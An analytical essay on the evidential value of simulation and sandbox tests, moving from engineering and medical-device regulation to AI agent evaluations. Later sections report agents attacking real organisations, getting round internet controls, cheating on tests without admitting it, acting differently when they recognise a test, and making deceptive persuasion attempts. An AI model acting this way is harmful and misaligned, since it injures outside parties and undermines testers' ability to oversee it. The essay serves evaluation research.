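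Some failures occurred in one setting but not in another. The two more artificial set-ups simplified important aspects of motion and sensing, while the mixture of real and virtual surroundings came closer to real sensing conditions. The particular errors found with a small indoor vehicle may not occur in a car on a motorway, but the method still applies. A manufacturer that replaces one simulated component at a time with a real one, as the engineers with the braking controller did, can find out which part of its simulation caused a wrong prediction.

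### Medical devices: more evidence where more depends on the model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* in November 2023. Under this guidance, the evidence the FDA asks for depends on what the simulation is for, not on a list of tests that simulation may or may not replace. The guidance builds on a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It covers models based on physics or physiology, but not stand-alone machine-learning models.

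The manufacturer first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's "context of use", which is the simulation's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the model's risk, which combines how much the simulation contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence ("model influence") and how much harm a wrong decision could cause ("decision consequence").

| | A wrong decision does little harm | A wrong decision may injure or kill |
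|---|---|---|
| Other evidence mostly settles the question | Modest evidence of credibility | More evidence |
| The simulation mostly settles it | More evidence | The most evidence |

*Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (2019), by Tina Morrison and colleagues, uses the example of a centrifugal blood pump, whose spinning parts can tear red blood cells. A flow simulation estimates how much damage they do. The pump may do the heart's work during an operation or support a failing heart for much longer. The pump and the simulation are the same in both cases, but a wrong estimate does more harm in the second, so the simulation needs a closer comparison with laboratory measurements before anyone relies on it for that use.

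The FDA guidance distinguishes eight categories of credibility evidence, including checks of the code and comparisons of the model with bench tests, measurements in living subjects, and data from whole populations. Manufacturers may also cite weaker evidence, such as that the model reproduces a known behaviour nobody built into it, or that its assumptions are plausible. The FDA counts calibration as evidence, but it treats a model's fit to the data used to tune it separately from validation against other data.

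Engineers use this approach to test implants for safety in MRI scanners. A scanner's radio waves can heat the tip of a pacemaker lead and burn the tissue around it. It would be unethical to look for the worst case by scanning patients until one is hurt, so engineers place the lead in a gel that conducts electricity roughly as the body does, measure the heating, and check whether their model predicts it. Then they compute the heating in digital bodies of different sizes, in many positions in the scanner. The gel measurements support the model of the lead and its surroundings, but the patients' anatomy comes from the digital bodies.

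Tying the demand for evidence to risk seems sensible. It also helps manufacturers, because a company that can't validate its model well enough can run more physical tests of the device instead, which reduces the model's influence and so the evidence required for it. One weakness is that influence and consequence measure how bad an error would be, not how likely it is. Two models with the same role go in the same cell of the table even if the physics behind one is much better understood, so the assessors have to account for that difference when they decide whether the evidence is good enough. The manufacturer also proposes both ratings and has an interest in low ones.

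In a January 2025 draft on artificial intelligence in decisions about drugs, the FDA extends the idea beyond physical models, using the same two components to set how much evidence an AI model needs.

### Substitute, extension or guide

Regulators sometimes let a simulation replace a physical test. Under the EU's general vehicle-approval regulation, 2018/858, a manufacturer may submit virtual tests for listed subjects, including the driver's field of vision and the shape of wheel guards, if it first shows that the program gives results comparable to physical ones. The shape of the car and the position of the driver's eyes determine whether a windscreen pillar blocks the driver's view, and the manufacturer knows both. Roush would expect a physical experiment to have no advantage here, because no unknown factor affects the answer.

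At the other extreme, simulation only helps people decide what to test. A maker of hip implants may compute the stresses in every size it sells and then break the weakest one on a machine. Fremont and colleagues likewise used their simulator to choose which crossings to stage. If the simulation is wrong, the engineers may waste a test or miss the worst case, but they don't treat its output as a measurement of an implant's strength.

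Most of the hard cases use simulation to extend a set of physical tests to conditions that the tests did not reach, as in the F-35 trials, the simulated cut-ins and the digital bodies in the scanner. In each case the rules require real measurements to support the model, but the simulated results matter most where those measurements are missing.

No rule can remove this difficulty, but engineers can measure how quickly a model's errors grow as conditions become less like those already tested. Suppose the braking program is wrong by half a metre on dry asphalt, one metre on wet asphalt and four metres on packed snow. An authority could reasonably accept its results for a damp road that nobody has tested, but would have good reason to refuse them for black ice and ask for a test with a real car on a frozen lake.

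## What is real and what is modelled in an AI sandbox test

A sandbox test of an AI model resembles the in-the-loop test of the braking controller. The AI model is usually real, and the testers supply artificial users, tools, files and websites so that nothing the model does can harm anyone. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. People call such a model an agent when other software carries out the commands it writes and returns the results, so that it can work through a long task by itself.

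The test is an experiment in Beisbart's sense, because the testers give the model a task and observe what it does to learn how that same model behaves. But the reactions of its surroundings have to be computed or invented, and that part is simulation. If the log shows that the model issued a command to delete a customer's files, the command is data about the model in that setting. Since the customer wasn't real, the claim that a real one would have lost her files is a prediction.

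Roush's condition that the object and the target be the same kind of thing is easy to meet for the model, since it is software, but harder for the product. After the test, the company may train the model further, or sell it with different instructions, tools and safeguards. Customers will give it other tasks, and may let it work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes how capable it appears and how difficult a task it can solve.

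### The Astra simulations

Some AI agents told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise have attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI was about to release, would do the same. It looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people trust and install. To keep the test harmless, AISI used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario. AISI ran Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

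Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Constantin (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, so its result is less informative than it seems. A model with Sol's attack rate would have a 5% chance of completing 46 runs without an attack.

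The figures are strong evidence of how Astra behaved in these scenarios. AISI had not asked for the attacks, and the set-up did not determine whether they would happen, so Beisbart's over-control argument does not apply to this part of the test. But whether an attack was completed also depended on the simulated outsiders, whose reactions were generated by the other language models. If real people are more suspicious, fewer attempts would succeed. The test therefore provides data on whether Astra attempted an attack, but only a prediction about whether the attack would have worked on real people.

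Unlike the braking program, a language model that simulates outsiders doesn't solve equations, so testers have no exact solution to compare its replies with. They can still validate it by comparing its replies with those of real computers and people.

| | In AISI's simulations | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A version from before release | The released version |
| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | Classifiers on |
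| Task | A cybersecurity exercise | Whatever customers ask for |
| Tools and targets | Replies from language models | Real computers, programs and websites |
| Answer to a request for permission | An automated message telling the model to use its best judgement | A person's decision, if anyone is watching |
| Consequences | None | Possible harm to real people |

### From 29.2% to a claim about real use

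Someone might conclude that Astra will attack outsiders in 29% of its sessions after release. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. The released version behaves like the one that AISI tested.
2. Nothing blocks the attacks. This is unlikely for ordinary customers, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to do so. OpenAI also says that it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.
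3. Customers' tasks resemble AISI's scenarios. Most don't, since AISI was looking for a kind of misconduct that had occurred in cybersecurity exercises.
4. Real computers and people react much as the simulated ones did.
5. Astra would act in the same way if it took the targets to be real. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results, because the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation.

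The figure is therefore more informative about other cybersecurity tests, in which testers also switch off the classifiers and set similar tasks. It is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. AISI had already run such a test, making 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI explains that it gave the agents live internet access so that they would work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed.

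That incident makes it more plausible that such behaviour also occurs against real targets, although Sol is a different model and two actions are too few to give a useful rate. AISI said that no model had escaped from a sandbox, since AISI itself had permitted the internet access. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that the conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

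A more modest claim, which rests on fewer assumptions, is that Astra failed to follow the evaluation's instructions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI sees the actions this way, even if awareness of the simulation influenced some of them. AISI checked whether the instructions had been clear enough by telling Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. According to Constantin, Astra then completed an attack in 4 of 49 runs in the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, compared with 26 of 50 before.

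Some of this drop could be due to chance. If AISI chose the ten scenarios because of those same 50 runs, their attack counts were probably a little high by luck and would tend to fall in a repeat. But even if all the scenarios had been equally risky, the rate would have fallen only to about 29%. At that rate, the chance of 4 or fewer attacks in 49 runs is about 1 in 3,000. So the clearer wording almost certainly made a difference, and many of the original attacks may have come from a generous reading of the rules, though the four remaining attacks are harder to excuse in this way.

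A refusal might have stopped Astra, but the test cannot show how it would respond to one because no run included a person who answered "no". Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, but it always received the same automated message. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this message as approval even after noting that it was probably automated.

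Astra did better in OpenAI's own comparison of the two models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct because they concern different tasks and count different things, so neither shows which model is safer in general. The Codex result is more useful to a company that wants an agent for routine programming, and AISI's is more useful to a laboratory planning a cybersecurity test.

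### A sandbox with real machines

Testers can also make more of the surroundings real. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a network it had built for a fictional research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network of Windows systems with working access controls and automated protection. A language model therefore did not have to make up how the computers would respond.

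The tested models had to gain control of the research part of the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it.

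Real equipment can contain unintended faults. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned, which let them skip a part of the exercise that was meant to come first. Unlike the braking controller's delay, this fault was in the test environment rather than in the system the testers were studying, and it made the network easier to attack than its design suggested.

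Unlike a real company's network, this one also had no users, no cloud services and no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well on the virtual machines. The models again ran without their safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

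These gaps matter less for claims about what a model can do than for claims about what it will not do. One success shows that a model can break into this network. Twelve successes in twelve attempts also put its chance of success there above about 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI regards the result as a minimum, since a larger budget, better tools or human guidance might allow the model to do more. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do not show that it could never succeed. To show that, AISI would need evidence that it had already tested the model with the budgets and tools that might allow it to succeed.

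### The weakest necessary evidence

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a general way to work out what conclusions such a test supports. It defines a sandbox as the whole controlled experiment around a system, including the means of stopping it and the records that remain afterwards. It describes a sandbox in terms of eight components and illustrates them with a mobile warehouse robot that handles goods. The robot's real control program and gripper run on a test stand connected to a model of the warehouse.

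| Component | In the warehouse test |
|---|---|
| System under test | The control program that the robot will use |
| Environment | A modelled warehouse, and a real gripper handling a contained load |
| Boundary | A separate network and a guarded work area |
| Controllable inputs | Where objects lie, and artificial delays in the signals |
| Monitoring | Measurements of force and the time of each command |
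| Intervention | A safety relay that trips if the force exceeds a limit |
| Preserved evidence | The measurements, the program's version and the gripper's calibration |
| Residual risk | Contact with people, and combinations of delays that nobody tested |

A missing record can undermine an otherwise good test. For example, without the calibration file, even a complete record of the forces may not support a claim about safe contact, because nobody can be sure what the readings mean.

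Singh and colleagues list fifteen dimensions for judging the evidence, and a claim may need only some of them. They group the assumptions that connect a test to a claim about deployment under six headings: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Fidelity, for example, is about how closely the artificial parts match the real ones, and coverage is about which conditions the test included. Their main rule is that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs.

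The warehouse test can provide good evidence that the gripper stays within its force limit for the tested objects and delays. Showing that the robot can safely work beside people also requires evidence about contact with people, which the test does not provide. More runs with boxes would not provide it either, however precise the measurements.

Singh and colleagues give another example, a robot that passes many simulated tests and then touches something unsafely in the real world. The simulator may have modelled the gripper as too ideal and the timing as too regular. Someone may also have tampered with the robot's training so that it misbehaves only when it sees a particular object. Each possibility needs its own test, since better measurements of the gripper cannot reveal a hidden trigger.

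Probability theory justifies the rule. If a claim depends on several premises all being true, the probability that they are all true cannot exceed that of the least probable one, but it can be much lower. For example, six independent premises that each have a probability of 90% have only a 53% chance of all being true. A reviewer who treats the weakest piece of evidence as a measure of the claim's strength, rather than as an upper limit, will therefore be overconfident.

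The rule also works only if somebody has listed everything the claim depends on, which brings back Downer's problem of relevance. The testers of Ariane 5's guidance system would not have graded the evidence about the inertial units' number format low, because nobody had listed the number format. Still, the rule prevents the common mistake of letting many runs make up for a condition that no run included. In the Astra case, the claim "without its classifiers, Astra sometimes attacks targets outside the exercise in these scenarios" has good evidence for everything it depends on. A claim about customers' sessions is limited by the lack of evidence about customers' tasks and the safeguards in operation.

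### Why testers keep the surroundings fixed

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, explain why testers often need controlled surroundings, even though real ones may seem better when so much depends on them. An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and also on the environment, the scoring method and the budget. If two models score 62 and 58 with the same harness under the same conditions, we can learn something about the models from the difference. But if each company has built its own harness, we are comparing two complete systems, and the better score may be due to the harness.

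Small differences can have large effects because each step of an agent's work depends on the ones before. The same model can give slightly different answers when run on different software, and one changed answer may lead to a different command and then a different result. A provider's filter may reject a request before it reaches the model, and a scoring program that checks only the final answer will count this as the model's failure. Search results also change, so scores on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web, depend on what the web contains that day, whereas BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents.

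Zhu and colleagues compare controlled testing to testing in a wind tunnel. Engineers comparing two wing shapes mount them the same way in the same airflow, and the measurements hold for those conditions. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with motor racing, where a lap time depends on the car, driver and tyres together, so it doesn't measure the engine alone. They want testers who report a score to state what they compared, which components they held fixed, whether they also varied the conditions, and which other results the score can be compared with.

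AISI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers. With them on, a low rate of attacks could have meant either that Astra rarely attempts attacks or that the classifiers work well. But customers use the complete system, so a decision about release also needs a test with the safeguards on. Comparing the two results would show how much safety depends on the classifiers. AISI's test with clearer instructions was a small example of what Zhu and colleagues call a robustness test, in which testers deliberately vary the conditions that the same model faces.

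### What the logs add

A score shows whether an agent reached its goal, but not how. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had examined for cheating in its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules exclude or that the task was not meant to allow. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Testers therefore have to look at what the agent did.

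In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that log analysis should be a standard part of testing. A log contains everything the agent received, each step it took, and how its answer was graded. Analysing it can help check three inferences people draw from a good score: that the agent has the ability being tested, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent did nothing dangerous on the way. For example, an agent can raise its score by finding the answers online, or lose points because a tool is missing.

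The paper's main example is an airline version of τ-Bench, a test in which an agent answers a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and follows the company's policy. The paper uses a strict score, which measures how often an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts at a task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task would score only about 33%, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

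Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent had failed, or that better agents had failed more often than weaker ones. They used these to write criteria for recognising a faulty task, had language models apply the criteria to the logs, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

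The logs thus showed that many apparent failures of the agent, the real part of the test, came from the modelled part around it. However, the rise in the score may be overstated. If the average was 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the good half, it was about 1.6% over the faulty half. Kirgis and colleagues had started by looking for tasks that agents failed, so they were less likely to notice faulty tasks that agents passed, and removing those could have lowered the score. But another group had independently found many of the same faults, so the researchers probably did not just discard difficult tasks.

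Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to find a weakness that was not visible in the overall scores. They examined 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline choosing between them would want to know this, because real customers also press for exceptions.

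Most of these logs are too long for people to read, so language models have to read them, and those models also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a particular kind of behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out a long task. They also want people to label a sample of logs that weren't used to write the criteria, so that testers can measure how often the model reading the logs is wrong. This seems sufficient for common faults, but the sample may contain too few rare harmful actions to show how many of them the model misses.

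### A thousand runs without a failure

Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times in a sandbox and finds no harmful action in the logs. By the 3/n rule, the developer can exclude failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 harmful sessions in a million similar ones.

This limit assumes the developer would have noticed every failure. If the log reader catches only half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles to about 6,000 in a million. The limit also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs are 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the developer has effectively tested only 20 cases. Up to 14% of such scenarios could still lead to harm.

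The 1,000 runs set no limit on how often the agent does harm in sessions unlike those tested. Customers might press the agent to break a rule in 1% of a million real sessions but in none of the test runs. If the agent gave in half the time, 5,000 sessions would be harmful, and the sandbox results would still show no harm.

Developers can reduce this gap by building scenarios from earlier failures, as AISI did after agents attacked real organisations during tests. These scenarios help them find known kinds of failure in a new model. According to Help Net Security, AISI considers it an "urgent and open technical question" how to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

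## Do sandbox results hold after release?

Developers test a model before release to learn how it will behave afterwards. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that these tests often fail to predict behaviour in real use. They call this the evaluation gap.

Sandbox results may not hold after release, partly because tests don't always measure what they should. For example, a model can sometimes use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. People also use models in too many ways for anyone to list in advance. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have got round this training just by putting a request in the past tense.

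Models with good scores can also behave badly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. The study shows that standard tests missed mistakes that a different test could find. It doesn't quite show that some harms appear only after release, as Bengio and colleagues infer, because the researchers found the mistakes without releasing the models.

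They also cite a medical study in which models with strong scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions". *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation* (Bhimani, 2025) describes this work on behalf of Hippocratic AI, the company that makes the system. Nurses and doctors, 6,234 in total, evaluated 307,038 calls as part of a method for testing the system's answers in many clinical scenarios. That description fits a very large test at least as well as ordinary patient care, so the study is weaker evidence about real use than it first seems.

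A result from SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, is more direct. Agents repair faults in real software projects, and automatic checks decide whether each repair works. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass. But this finding still doesn't compare how often the same model misbehaves in a test and after release.

### Forecasts checked against real use

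A team at OpenAI has made that comparison. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with real conversations. Their method has five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
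2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, counts each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same things in real conversations with the new model.

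Real people wrote the users' messages, but the setting in which the new model answers is artificial, including the results of any web searches or other tools.

The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool, across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real figures. That makes the comparison a fairly severe test, although the team had updated its method after the model's release. The comparisons for earlier models were entirely retrospective.

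Over 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model, so using the previous model's rates as the forecast would probably give a high correlation too. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they were no more accurate on average.

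The forecasts were more useful where rates had changed. For 11 kinds, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation beat the simple guess on eight of these. It predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of the kinds. On those, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, barely above chance.

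The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The team predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. This kept the users and the model the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the artificial setting. The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the test replies and the software in the product. It also found that errors from the setting and from the change in users can partly cancel, as the two errors in the damp-road program did.

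The check after release can't reveal a fault in the grader. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies, the figures from before and after release are both half what they should be, and the forecast still looks accurate. The team had validated its graders earlier, but it acknowledges that the graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The ChatGPT study left out business customers and programming agents, so its forecasts apply mostly to ordinary chat.

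### An object that can recognise the test

A car's brakes grip the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring them, but a language model responds to the text it receives, and test text often differs from what customers write. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that someone is testing it.

Williams and colleagues measured this ability in GPT-5.2. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that could tell the difference this well, and misbehaved whenever it saw no sign of a test, would misbehave in about 1% of the tests and about 95% of real conversations. The study gives no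 evidence that GPT-5.2 does this, but tests with such obvious clues could not rule it out.

Earlier systems have also behaved differently when tested. The digital organisms in Avida evolved to perform worse when they received the test environment's inputs. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software cut pollution only when it recognised an official emissions test, which researchers uncovered by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model's developers may not know whether training has produced a similar response.

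The likelihood ratio shows how much such a response can reduce the value of a test. In an invented example, a developer is 90% confident that a model is safe, and safe models pass a test 95% of the time. How much she learns from the result depends on how often unsafe models pass.

| Result | Confidence if unsafe models pass 20% of the time | Confidence if unsafe models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
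| Pass | 98% | 90.5% |
| Fail | 36% | 82% |

In the right-hand column, a pass hardly changes her confidence, and even a failure changes it much less than before. An unsafe model can have this effect without recognising every test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests and always passes those, and passes 20% of the others, its overall pass rate is *a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), which is 90% when *a* is 0.875. Repeating the same test doesn't help much, because it contains the same clues each time.

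### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and research on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test has given mixed results.

Some experiments do show an effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one in which Anthropic used steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it works, to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention that it might be in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), other researchers changed how often a model took covert actions by adding remarks about testing to its chain of thought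 or removing them.

However, the same paper cites another study in which such changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also reports a comparison of 25 models that looked for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model complies with requests depending on whether it believes it is being observed. Only five had a gap of more than 1%.

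These findings are compatible, since they concern different models and different kinds of behaviour. They give a tester no general correction to apply, so she has to measure the effect for the model she wants to release. Unfortunately, each way of doing this has a weakness:

- She can count how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought. This gives only a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and outsiders often see only part of the reasoning.
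- She can ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test. It may say yes because she asked, without having recognised the test while it was working on the task.
- She can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish tests from real use by the model's internal activity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that such probes work. But a probe may detect a difference that has no influence on what the model does.

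*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to produce a marker when it recognises a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. Other researchers can then check whether their detection methods find the cases that the marker reveals. A method that works on this model may still fail on models that weren't trained this way.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess an advanced model for misaligned behaviour because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable. This was reasonable, since the evaluator didn't know which column of the table applied.

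### Making a test look like real use

Testers can try to remove the clues that reveal a test, and simulating conversations from real messages does this quite well. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised a test and how often it reasoned about oversight of its work, which they call metagaming. Metagaming occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the runs in two groups of traditional alignment tests, which look for behaviour that the developer does not intend. In the simulated conversations, every measure of awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real conversations.

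This is harder for agents, because they may take hundreds of actions whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems would be too dangerous, so Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the results of the agent's commands. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, and gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to online services.

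They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. But the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. A plausible result can also be wrong. If the simulator invents a believable error message where the real service would have worked, the agent may then act quite differently.

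Steering is another way to reduce evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which researchers made a model's outputs more like those in real use by changing its internal activity. The drawback is that steering alters the model, which was the only real part of the test, and customers will use the model without this change.

### Tests that reached real systems

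In July 2026 three organisations learned that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during their cybersecurity tests. Anthropic describes its own cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been asked to find hidden information in a fictional network, and were told that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Neither company noticed until the review.

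Anthropic used the models' written reasoning to work out what each took its situation to be.

| Model | Runs | How it treated the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | As the fictional target at first, later as real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | As possibly real early on, then as part of a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | As part of the exercise until late in the run, then as real | Stopped |

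Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional company in its exercise. In two of its four runs, it recognised that the company was real but then reasoned that it must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

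Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, but rightly warns against concluding much from so few runs. If the four runs of Opus 4.7 are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that its chance of continuing in that scenario was at least 47%. The research model's single run is consistent with a model that stops only one time in twenty.

OpenAI's case was different, because its models got round the controls that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models gained access to parts of its own research infrastructure and to systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal-only research model with reduced safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and acted "in pursuit of solving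 the evaluation problem", so they seem to have used the outside systems to do better on the test. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers this as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developers intended) as of security. Anthropic thinks its own incidents were closer to an operational failure.

The third organisation was AISI, which had allowed its agents to use the internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 runs. Its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Scientific American reports that 17 of the actions came from runs of Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the case that worried AISI most, an agent made a sustained and possibly deceptive attempt to get a software project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer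 refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's description of the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the agents believed the targets were real.

### Are these runs field data?

These runs used real models on real computers and had real consequences, so they were closer to field tests than most sandbox runs are. But few customers will use a model under the conditions of these runs. The testers gave the models hacking tasks and switched off some or all of the usual safeguards, and Anthropic also gave its models false information about where they were.

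Anthropic says the safeguards in its released products would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both claims are predictions about the complete product. The companies can partly test these predictions by running the recorded actions through the safeguards, but an agent might have tried something else if a safeguard had stopped it.

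The runs are therefore poor evidence of how often these models harm anyone in ordinary use. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but many of the other runs may have had no working internet connection. AISI's rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) is an average over seven models, five of which took no unsanctioned action.

These runs are, however, field data about testing. They show what can happen when a laboratory runs capable agents without their usual safeguards and the agents can reach the internet. For that claim, the test conditions and the conditions of use are the same. A laboratory planning another such test can learn from these runs to check the connections itself and watch the agents while they work.

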